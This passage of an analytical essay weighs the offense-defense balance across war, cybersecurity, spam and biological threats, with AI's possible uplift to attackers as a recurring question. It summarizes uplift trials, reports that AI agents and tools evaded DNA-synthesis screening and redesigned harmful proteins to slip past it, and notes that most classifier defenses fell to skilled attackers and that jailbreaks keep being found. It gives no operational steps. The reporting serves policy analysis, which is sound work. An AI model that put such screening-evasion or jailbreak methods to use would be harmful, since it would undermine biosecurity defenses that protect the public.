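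Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had an estimated $1 billion and specialists who included doctors and engineers, according to Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*. In the first half of the 1990s it ran what Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls the most extensive biological weapons program outside any government. The cult attempted several biological attacks, but none is known to have killed anyone. Its leaders kept changing projects, and its scientists were short of food and sleep. The cult did kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but with a chemical weapon.

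Aum is a good test of the claim that attackers can try again after they fail. Hardly anyone outside the cult realized that it was attempting biological attacks until after the police raided it in 1995, so its failures had few consequences for it. In the earlier formula, *c*, the chance that a failure ends the campaign, was close to zero. The cult's biological attacks still all failed. The attempts were far from independent, because the same people repeated mistakes they didn't understand.

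The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the army's biodefense laboratory. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the material had come from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had a government laboratory and decades of training, so tacit knowledge would not have been a barrier for him, and he gained that knowledge in a defensive program.

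Decontaminating the buildings cost hundreds of millions of dollars, surely far more than the attacker spent. But that figure measures the damage, not the cost of defense. Preventing the attack might have required only closer supervision of a few laboratories.

#### Few groups have tried

There is very little evidence that terrorists can't cause mass casualties with biological weapons. Bleek counts Aum Shinrikyo's program and the 2001 anthrax letters as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind. Neither caused mass casualties, but if each had had an independent 50% chance of doing so, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that both would fail.

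The number may be low for several reasons. Groups may have looked into biological weapons and given up because they are hard to make, in which case the low count is evidence of that difficulty. Most violent groups also have political goals that a pandemic wouldn't serve, and a contagious disease can spread to the attacker's own people. The last two reasons wouldn't stop a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible, as Aum did.

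State programs are better evidence of how hard it is to build biological weapons, since they had more people, more money and many years. Ouagrham-Gormley studied the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs as well as Aum's and found that each failed in one or more of the ways she describes, according to *Book review*, a review of her book on the writer Gwern Branwen's website. But the American and Soviet programs eventually built weapons, so a large enough organization can overcome the barriers.

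In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that talk about unconventional weapons has become "fantastical" and that nightmare scenarios have taken over policy. The historical record supports them on small groups without experienced scientists. It is much less reassuring about small groups that include one or two people as skilled as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, or that could get the missing skill from AI.

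### Natural epidemics as a test of defense

Natural epidemics show how well defense works when nobody is trying to defeat it. They also show that defenders don't have to stop every infection. An outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case would otherwise infect *R* people, defenders have to prevent more than this share of infections:

1 − 1/R

If a disease has an R of 3, meaning each infected person infects three others on average, preventing just over two-thirds of those infections is enough to end the epidemic. By contrast, a city under nuclear attack has to stop practically every warhead.

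Partial measures also multiply. Suppose that one measure cuts infections by 30%, a second cuts them by another 30% and a third by 40%. None would be enough alone, but together they give

3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.88

and the outbreak dies out. This assumes that the measures work independently and that people keep them up. Both assumptions often fail, because the people who ignore one measure tend to ignore the others.

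#### Smallpox

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. When the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensive campaign in 1967, 10 to 15 million people still caught it each year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, less than the world had been spending every year on vaccination and care.

At first the smallpox eradication campaign tried to vaccinate nearly everyone. Later it focused on finding each case quickly and vaccinating the people around it, which stopped outbreaks even in places where many people had no immunity. So defenders don't always have to protect the whole population if they can find infected people in time.

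Smallpox was an unusually easy target, however. Nearly every case was visible, no animals carried the virus, and one dose of vaccine protected people for years. Even so, defenders needed 181 years to eradicate the disease after the vaccine was introduced in 1796. Most people who catch polio have no symptoms. The campaign to eradicate it began in 1988 with a target date of 2000, and has cost more than $20 billion without succeeding. HIV has killed over 40 million people and still has no vaccine, although drugs now keep most treated patients alive.

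#### COVID-19

Vaccine designers were astonishingly fast in 2020. These are the main steps after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 10 January:

| Step | Days after publication |
|---|---|
| Moderna and US government scientists settled on a vaccine design | 3 |
| The first volunteer received a dose | 66 |
| Britain began vaccinating the public | 333 |
| Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose | 721 |

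Design, the first row, took three days, about 1% of the time before public vaccination began. Testing and manufacturing took most of the rest, so instantaneous design by AI would have saved only those three days. Optimists emphasize design speed. An article in the defense publication War on the Rocks (2026) points out that designers can write the code for an mRNA vaccine within hours of learning a pathogen's sequence, and argues that this speed could be decisive against engineered threats.

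Distributing the vaccines took longer still. The WHO estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, counting indirect effects such as overloaded hospitals. About 70% of those deaths came in 2021, after vaccines existed. Software has the same problem when organizations haven't installed an available patch.

Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year. Another Imperial team later calculated that about 8.3 million more people would have survived if vaccines had been ready in 100 days, a target that several governments have since adopted. The International Monetary Fund put the loss of economic output from the pandemic through 2024 at $13.8 trillion.

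Some countries kept deaths low before they had any vaccine. New Zealand closed its borders and traced cases, and it recorded 25 deaths from COVID-19 in 2020, about five per million people. The United States recorded around 350,000, more than 1,000 per million. Both countries faced the same virus, so much of the American toll reflects how the country defended itself. New Zealand is also remote and small, which helped, and its border controls separated families for nearly two years.

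COVID-19 spread worldwide and killed millions while well-funded governments were trying to stop it, which is a serious problem for the view that defense wins easily. Roger Brent, Greg McKelvey and Jason Matheny called the coronavirus "an unthinking adversary" and warned that thinking adversaries could design something deadlier, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The threat of biological conflict is rising. Are we prepared?* (2024). The pandemic therefore can't show how well defenses would work against an attacker who had studied them.

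### Can AI supply the missing skill?

If tacit knowledge has been the main barrier, AI's effect on the balance depends heavily on whether it can replace that knowledge. Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that it can. In a podcast that George Mason University (2024) describes, she argued that new tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve.

By early 2025 there was some reason to think she was wrong. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems. Researchers use the word uplift for how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task. A test score doesn't measure uplift, because a novice may not know what to ask the model or how to carry out its answer.

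Early controlled studies found little uplift, but they tested models that are now obsolete and asked people only to write plans. In a RAND experiment with 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023, teams with AI did not write significantly more viable plans than teams with only the internet. A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2025 tested practical skills, but it had ten participants, too few to detect any effect that wasn't very large.

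#### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave half of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other half had only the internet. Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus, for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

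| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI | Success with AI relative to without (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Completed the easiest core task, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (difference not significant) |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all the data | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

On the main measure, five people succeeded without AI and four with it. The uncertainty interval includes the possibilities that AI cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Few people succeeded because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

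AI seems to have helped somewhat with partial progress. More of the people who had it completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also ordered materials sooner but not more accurately, since the models often gave wrong answers on the task that involved analyzing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Videos may be better than text at showing people what to do with their hands.

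The trial may overstate what a novice could achieve, because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, find materials or join the steps into one process. The models were from mid-2025 and participants had four hours of training in how to use them, so the trial may also understate what AI can do now.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were further off than people with a record of accurate forecasting, although the groups were small. After hearing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a disastrous human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found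 that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

#### Planning and computer work

AI helps much more with work that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who used only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not making full use of them.

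In an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with a little scientific training wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some used a language model from the start, some added it on a second day, and some had only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Some of the AI-assisted plans contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons.

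Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded people with more training, who may be the greater concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers. In 2026, Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates. Those with AI scored much higher on planning tasks than those without, though graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

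Evidence about how the newest models perform in the laboratory is still scarce. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small planning trial that compared the company's model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection's laboratory trials were still at an early stage. The physical barrier held in the largest test so far, but that test used models more than a year old.

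### Defenses that work before a vaccine

RAND lists the number of possible pathogens among the asymmetries that favor attackers. That advantage holds against vaccines, which usually protect against one disease each, but an air filter can work without anyone knowing which virus is in the air. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of protection for severe attacks, and RAND explains that such measures matter most when vaccines or drugs are not yet available. Aman Patel also co-wrote the study that found biology favoring offense.

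The physics of clean air is simple. In a well-mixed room, the amount of airborne virus that people breathe in is roughly proportional to

1 / (rate of clean air supply)

so tripling the supply cuts the dose by two-thirds. For a disease with an R of 3 that spread only through shared indoor air, tripling the supply everywhere would bring the outbreak to the point where it stops growing. No real program would do so well, since people also infect each other at close range and at home.

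Filters can supply the clean air, and portable ones for a single room cost about $100 to a few hundred dollars. The field evidence that they prevent infections is weaker than the physical case for them. In a randomized trial in Australian nursing homes, residents had fewer respiratory infections when their rooms had filters, but the difference in the main analysis was not statistically significant.

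Germicidal ultraviolet light kills or disables microbes in the air. In a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. The air infected 35% of one group on days without the lamps, and 9.5% of another group on days with lamps on near the ward's ceiling. In trials in American schools in the 1940s, lamps seemed to prevent measles where children met mainly in class, but were less effective where they also met on crowded buses.

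A reusable respirator filters the air its wearer breathes. At $30 each, respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. Those workers could then keep food, water and power supplies going even if everyone else had to stay at home. Respirators work only if they fit and people wear them, and a stockpile is useless if nobody can distribute it in the first weeks of an outbreak.

#### Finding an outbreak sooner

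Early detection gains its value from exponential growth. If cases double every four days, discovering an outbreak 28 days sooner means that it is smaller by a factor of

2^(28/4) = 128

A health department might be able to trace 100 infected people but not 12,800. One way to catch an outbreak early is to sequence the genetic material in wastewater and look for anything that is growing quickly, which can reveal a new disease before doctors recognize it. This works only if enough people in the area are infected to leave a detectable trace, and officials have to act on an ambiguous signal. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses COVID-19 to diagnose the failures of existing monitoring systems. It also calls for better ways to trace an attack to its source, since an attacker who expects to be identified has more to lose.

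In 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on pandemic preparedness, including vaccines, monitoring and protective equipment. Congress never provided most of the money. That is about 0.5% of the output the world lost to COVID-19, so the plan would have paid for itself if it cut the chance of another such pandemic by half a percentage point. This makes it a good investment for defenders, even if an attack would cost less.

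#### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check each request for dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. This screening happens before any outbreak, and it makes a failed attempt riskier for the attacker, because a suspicious order can lead investigators to the buyer. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily, but a buyer they reject can try a less careful supplier, so many biosecurity experts want governments to require screening.

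AI can weaken this defense too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on a test of evading such screening. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins in ways that screening software often missed. They told the software's makers before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

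### When publishing research helps defenders

The Microsoft team had to decide how much to publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, had set out the general problem, focusing on AI research but drawing on other fields. Publishing a discovery helps attackers if they can use it and would not have made it themselves. It helps defenders if it leads them to a solution they can put in place widely and soon.

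Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the maker can write a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that the same holds for AI research, where a problem may have no easy fix. Biological threats can be even harder to fix, because a vaccine may take a year to develop and must be physically distributed.

Publishing the coronavirus sequence was an easy decision. Vaccine designers could start work within hours, and the virus was already spreading, so the sequence came too late to help anyone start a pandemic. Deciding how much of the Microsoft discovery to publish was harder. Defenders needed it to repair their software, but the full details might have helped someone evade any program without the update. The researchers published the main findings and let a separate organization decide who could see the rest.

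The need for tacit knowledge has made publishing advanced biology papers safer, since most people who can use them are scientists with legitimate jobs. If AI gives novices that knowledge, a paper that was harmless in 2020 could become dangerous.

Some researchers therefore want to restrict certain data now. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes one proposal for a tiered system that would give legitimate scientists access to the most easily misused datasets. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so the greater concern is open data and tools from universities. Restricting those could slow science, including the development of vaccines and treatments.

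## What decides which side wins across these cases

Confident forecasts have gone wrong in both directions. This table compares the main predictions with the results.

| Case | Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1914 | A quick offensive will win the war | Years of trench warfare | Failed |
| France, 1930s | Defense will hold | Germany won in six weeks | Failed |
| Drones, before 2022 | They favor attackers | Attackers near the front can hardly move | Failed so far |
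| Bombers, 1932 | They will always get through, and the next war will end civilization | Nearly all got through at night, and Britain carried on | Held literally, consequence failed |
| Nuclear missiles | No defense can save cities from a large attack | No country has built one that clearly could | Held |
| Ciphers, 1841 | People can solve any cipher | The one-time pad is unbreakable, and AES has held for 25 years | Failed |
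| Software | One flaw is enough, so attackers have the advantage | Break-ins are common, but most organizations keep working | Held literally, consequence disputed |
| Spam, early 2000s | Spam will ruin email | Filters stop nearly all of it | Failed |
| Spam, 2004 | Spam will be solved in two years | It got worse for years | Failed |
| Defenses for classifiers | They stop nearly all attacks | 42 of 44 fell at least partly to skilled attackers | Failed |
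| Biological terrorism | A small group can kill huge numbers | Nobody has, but very few have tried | Untested |
| Vaccines | Fast design can beat a new disease | Design took three days in 2020, and millions still died | Held literally, consequence failed |

Of the eight predictions that favored attackers, only the one about nuclear missiles held outright. This fits Van Evera's view that people imagine offense dominance more often than it exists, but none of the four predictions that favored defenders held outright either.

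The predictions about bombers and vaccines were both right about one step, reaching the city or designing the vaccine, but wrong about how much the outcome depended on it.

### How fast each side's costs grow

Encryption is hard to break because each added bit of key doubles the attacker's work and costs the user almost nothing. With missiles, the defender's costs grow faster than the attacker's. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a model of a warship that divides *D* interceptors evenly among *A* incoming missiles, where each interceptor has a chance *P* of hitting its missile. If every missile that gets past the interceptors hits the ship, the expected number of hits is

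A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose each interceptor works half the time and the ship can survive an average of two hits. The ship then needs 16 interceptors against 8 missiles, 48 against 16, and 320 against 64. So when the attacker goes from 8 missiles to 64, eight times as many, the defender has to buy twenty times as many interceptors.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of land war and software, growth on both sides eventually helps the defender. They list four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern:

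- The defender wins at any point that it covers fully.
- With enough effort, the defender can cover every point.
- With less effort, it leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and one success is enough to do some damage.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they formed a wall around the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think defensive drones might meet it, since drones can hover and coordinate.

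Air filters come closer to meeting the second condition than vaccines do, because one filter covers every airborne pathogen.

Cost alone doesn't explain Stuxnet well, since the attackers went ahead even though they probably spent far more than Iran did. A cheap defense protects a defender only if the attacker runs out of money or loses interest first.

### How much failure a defender can survive

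Defense is easier when it doesn't have to stop every attack. An email provider can let a little spam through, and a health department can end an epidemic without preventing every infection, but a single nuclear warhead that gets through can devastate a city.

A defense can succeed even when it has no room for failure. A single fast way to break AES would expose everyone who relies on it, but AES has held because near-perfect protection takes little computing power. Cities have no such protection from nuclear missiles, and they have survived probably in large part because of the threat of retaliation.

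The outcome also depends on whether the victim can undo the damage. A company with good backups can restore its files after an attack, but a government can't make its old messages secret again once an enemy has decrypted them. According to Lohn, many scholars argue that cyberattacks have historically had small, reversible effects, though he thinks this may understate the value of long-term spying.

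But some permanent losses are bearable. Equifax couldn't take back the data that intruders stole, yet the company survived and most of the people affected lived much as before. Permanence is decisive only when the loss is also enormous, as it would be if a pandemic killed most of humanity.

### Repairs and the last move

Gmail can change its filter for all its users at once, whereas each hospital in England had to install the patch that would have stopped WannaCry. This difference explains a lot about spam and software, but much less about chatbots. An AI company can also update a chatbot for all its users at once, but that helps only when someone knows how to fix the problem, and people keep finding new jailbreaks.

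It also matters who adapts last. Designers of classifier defenses usually published a fixed defense, which attackers could then study for as long as they liked. Spam filters, by contrast, keep learning after each new campaign. But adapting last helps only if there is still a weakness to find. The design of AES has stayed the same for a quarter of a century, and attackers have gained almost nothing despite having every chance to respond.

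A good response can also come too late. Italian engineers took about thirty years to develop a defense against mobile siege guns. British night fighters became effective only in the spring of 1941, when the Blitz was nearly over.

Lohn has become more worried about software partly because attackers adapt faster. In a December 2025 op-ed, which CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes, he warned that layered defenses may break down against attackers who can adapt on a large scale.

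### When failed attacks are free

When attacks failed, bomber crews died and spammers lost the use of hijacked computers, but someone who fails to jailbreak a chatbot may lose only a few seconds.

A failed attempt can even take up more of the defender's time than the attacker's. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how AI-generated reports of nonexistent flaws burden the programs that pay people to report real ones. A language model can write a plausible report in seconds, but an expert may need hours or days to review it. If a report takes ten seconds to write and five hours to reject, the defender spends 1,800 times as long on it as the sender.

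The same paper cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in patches they offer to software projects. Attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending, and automated defenses caught only around 62% of the malicious patches. An attacker who submits three independent patches would have about a 76% chance of getting at least one past the automated defenses (1 − 0.62³ ≈ 0.76), though a human reviewer might still catch it.

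Aum Shinrikyo doesn't fit this pattern, because its failed biological attacks had few consequences for the group, yet it never carried one out successfully. Being able to try again doesn't help an attacker much if it doesn't understand why the last attempt failed.

### Tabarrok's argument that the balance rarely changes

A much simpler view is that technology hardly ever changes the balance much. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that anyone who expects AI to do so therefore has the burden of proof. He offers three kinds of evidence:

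- War deaths. The share of the world's population that dies in war each year has varied a lot since 1400, but it shows almost no long-run trend. Tabarrok doubts that any theory of the balance can explain why the rate was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft.
- Cyberattacks. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. Yet no country has gained a decisive advantage, and viruses and ransomware still endanger only a small part of the online economy.
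- Biological attacks. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable effect on how often biological attacks happen or how much damage they do.

His tentative explanation is that attackers must also defend. An invader has to hold the land it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes land easier to conquer also makes it easier to lose afterward, so it may do little for either side overall.

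In a later post, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, Tabarrok adds that defenders adapt. He compares fears about offense with predictions that civilization would collapse when oil ran short. The forecasters assumed oil prices would keep rising but ignored the substitutes that high prices would encourage.

His example is presidential assassination. Accurate rifles let assassins shoot from a distance, but presidents responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. The American record fits this fairly well. Assassins killed three presidents between 1865 and 1901, all at close range, and have killed one in the 125 years since, with a rifle.

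Tabarrok applies the same reasoning to a $10 billion aircraft carrier that $10,000 worth of drones could sink. He argues that the navy won't simply lose its carriers, because it will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than the carriers are worth.

That seems right about losses, but it still implies a large shift in the balance toward offense. If the navy had to spend $1 billion to stop $10,000 worth of drones, offense would be dominant in the strict sense even if no carrier ever sank. The argument also holds only if an affordable countermeasure exists. Nobody has found one that protects cities from a large missile attack, though cities are worth far more than carriers.

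### Do war deaths measure the balance?

The death rate in war depends on many things besides how hard it is to attack. Defense was very strong on the Western Front, and millions of soldiers died there. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and small, so deaths could fall as offense gets stronger.

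Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that the balance is a property of two particular opponents, so a worldwide total can't measure it directly. He suggests looking at territory. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled less than 1%. But large states may have grown because they had superior resources, not because attacking was easy.

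A flat average can also hide opposite trends. Fearon notes that great powers have fought one another less and less often since 1495, but that those wars have become deadlier on average. One war that kills a million people adds as much to the total as ten that kill 100,000 each.

The death rate has also varied widely, from roughly 1 to more than 100 per 100,000 people a year. In today's population of just over 8 billion, that would be about 80,000 to more than 8 million deaths a year. Tabarrok's graph uses a logarithmic scale, which makes the line look flatter.

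A temporary shift toward offense can be enough to destroy a defender. Better fortresses came too late for the garrison of Monte San Giovanni. O'Keefe makes the same point about conquered societies in general, which gained nothing from the fact that their conquerors would one day have to defend themselves.

Ben Stewart, replying to Tabarrok, lists castles, cannon, machine guns and tanks as technologies that seem to have shifted the balance between offense and defense. He agrees that such shifts may have little effect on how often large wars break out.

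The best support for Tabarrok is Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), which examined railroads, the artillery and small arms revolution, tanks and nuclear weapons. Lieber concluded that technology can occasionally favor one side, which suggests that large shifts are uncommon, as Tabarrok says. He also concluded that beliefs about a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war, which is another reason not to look for these shifts in death rates.

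#### Why losses online might stay small

People put valuables only where they can protect them. Suppose merchants will sell online only if thieves take no more than 1% of their sales. With strong encryption, they might sell $1 trillion worth of goods and lose $10 billion. With weak encryption, they might sell only $10 billion worth and lose $100 million. Thieves take 1% in both cases, even though defense is far better with strong encryption.

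Cryptographers invented public-key encryption in the 1970s, and online shopping now depends on it. It was a huge gain for defenders, but it looks like stability in Tabarrok's evidence because people responded to safer communication by moving more of their lives online, which gave attackers more to steal.

Spending is a better, though imperfect, place to look for a shift. Tabarrok reports that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, or almost fivefold in total. He thinks this matches the growth of the economy and of the share of it that is online. A budget can grow because an organization has more to protect, so this increase doesn't show that each dollar's worth of assets became harder to protect.

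The small losses may also reflect a shortage of attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that software has more flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If so, many companies have escaped because nobody has got around to attacking them. AI could end this stability by adding to that capacity, even if no single break-in becomes easier than it is for a skilled person today.

Lawfare argues that automation makes the least difference when states attack large, well-funded organizations. Governments and big banks might therefore see little change while small firms suffer many more attacks.

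#### Attackers with nothing to defend

Wei Dai, also replying to Tabarrok, points out that a person who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon is not also a defender. David Manheim adds that if the balance was stable in the past because attackers also had to defend themselves, biological weapons should worry us more, because some of the people who might use them don't need to defend themselves.

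This is a serious problem for Tabarrok's explanation. It doesn't undermine his evidence about biological attacks, but that evidence is weak too, because sequencing a genome means reading DNA, which doesn't teach anyone how to grow a pathogen or turn it into a weapon. If practical skill was the main barrier, a millionfold fall in the price of sequencing would have had little effect anyway.

O'Keefe extends the point about defense to AI systems, which might not share human weaknesses.

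### How much a base rate can say

Most claims that a new weapon will change everything have been wrong, and this is still a good reason to be skeptical of the next one. But the strength of that evidence depends on how many comparable cases there are.

Suppose that 20 major technologies have appeared since 1400 and none has permanently upset the balance. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* cases without it, the rule gives the next case a probability of

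1 / (n + 2)

For 20 technologies, that is about 5%. But perhaps only technologies that could let a small group kill millions of people are relevant. If there have been three of these, the same rule gives 20%, so the estimate depends mainly on which technologies we count.

The replies to O'Keefe's post include an extreme example. Vasco Grilo used combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 to estimate the annual chance that war will cause human extinction, and got about one in 16 trillion. He says the estimate could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. It extrapolates from wars in which nobody made large-scale use of today's most destructive weapons.

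Gwern Branwen gives a reason to distrust such extrapolation in his reply to Tabarrok. Scientists have little doubt that governments could build nuclear bombs far larger than any yet made, or bombs designed to leave lasting radioactive contamination, but no government has had a practical use for them. Their absence from the record therefore reflects the aims of the few governments that could have built them, perhaps fewer than ten, and is very weak evidence about what is possible.

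Long peaceful periods are also weaker evidence than they look. Grilo quotes a 2018 study by Aaron Clauset, which found that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Clauset's method accounts for wars being rare and a few of them being enormous. A simpler calculation from the nineteenth-century rate of great-power wars makes luck seem a much less likely explanation for the same peace, so the conclusion depends on the method.

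#### Catastrophes that leave no historians

A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. If 1,000 planets each had a one in 1,000 risk of such a disaster every year, about 550 would still have people after 600 years. Those people would find no extinction in their 600 years of history, but neither would people on much safer planets. The survivors couldn't tell from that alone which kind of planet they lived on.

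This objection applies only to disasters that would have left nobody to record them. It can't account for the low losses from ransomware, because people would have survived to report higher ones. Smaller catastrophes are useful evidence for the same reason. If wars or engineered diseases regularly killed one person in 100, historians would know, and everyone would have reason to worry about something worse.

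#### A fixed delay

New technology can also end even a long record of successful defense by speeding up every step except one. Another reply to Tabarrok suggests that defenders may depend on people, who don't react much faster than they used to. Suppose an attack takes 30 days and the defense takes 20, including 2 for officials to decide. If AI makes everything except that decision ten times faster, the attack takes 3 days and the defense 3.8. The attacker now finishes first, even though both sides have the same technology.

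#### Which cases people remember

The table at the start of this section can't provide a base rate either, because people remember striking mistakes. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasts are right, and historians retell a tenth of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones. Readers will hear of 8 correct forecasts and 10 wrong ones, and will conclude that forecasters are usually wrong.

Research on AI security may be biased toward attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) examined 16 surveys and found that 11 cited more papers about attacks than about defenses. In the most lopsided survey, the ratio was more than 34 to 1. The surveys that cited more defense papers usually did so because they were about a particular kind of defense. A reader could easily mistake the number of published attacks for evidence that attacking is easier.

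Secrecy can bias the record in either direction. A company may never discover that a foreign government copied its files, and a government may never learn that a terrorist group abandoned a plan because it looked too hard. It is therefore better to start with a modest presumption that a new technology won't dramatically shift the balance, then check how it changes costs, repair times and the consequences of failure. One good measurement of any of these could reasonably outweigh the presumption.

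## The premise in arguments about people misusing AI

Most arguments for restricting AI because people might misuse it have four steps. AI will give many more people the ability to do great harm. Some of those people will want to do it. Defenders won't be able to stop them or repair the damage in time. So companies or governments should limit access to the most capable models.

Offense dominance comes in at the third step. Some writers argue for it, others assume it, and still others need only a weaker claim, such as that attackers will do severe harm before defenders catch up. The weaker claim is easier to defend but justifies less, since a danger that lasts two years is not a reason for permanent restrictions.

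### One weakness is enough

Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphael Segerie rely heavily on the one-success argument in the passage on cyberattacks in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, but they cite nothing for it. They add that AI can attack in minutes rather than weeks and that many organizations struggle with even basic security. Those are better reasons, because they concern how long defenders take to respond, which researchers can measure.

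Grey and Segerie also cite an experiment in which AI agents could hack some websites for about $10 an attempt, roughly an eighth of the price of human expertise. This price alone doesn't show that AI helps attackers more than defenders, because the owner of a website could pay the same $10 to find the security hole first.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, goes further in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*. It adds to the one-success argument that users can take months to install a patch. It also argues that people are "at a disadvantage" against technologies nobody has thought of yet, because they don't know what is coming or how to defend against it. But ignorance about a technology is no evidence about which side it will help, and radar, which Baldwin knew nothing about in 1932, helped the defenders.

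The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more even-handed and says it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cybersecurity. It cites both work on how AI endangers poorly defended organizations and a proposal to favor defenders by giving them better access to AI. It leans toward offense only in biology, where it relies on one RAND study that did not measure the balance between offense and defense.

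### Bostrom's easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

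He thinks secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. In his optimistic scenario, after a few cities had blown up, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, paid informers and executed people on the spot for owning forbidden materials.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. "By default" means in a world like today's, where states can't reliably stop small groups or cooperate on the most serious problems, and where a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He counts a civilization as devastated if at least 15% of the world's people die, or if world output falls by more than half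 for more than a decade.

Bostrom assumes offense dominance in the easy nukes story to ask what would follow, so the story is not evidence that any real technology favors attackers. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis doesn't always require an attacker. If climate change were several times worse than it is, the ordinary choices of billions of people could devastate civilization.

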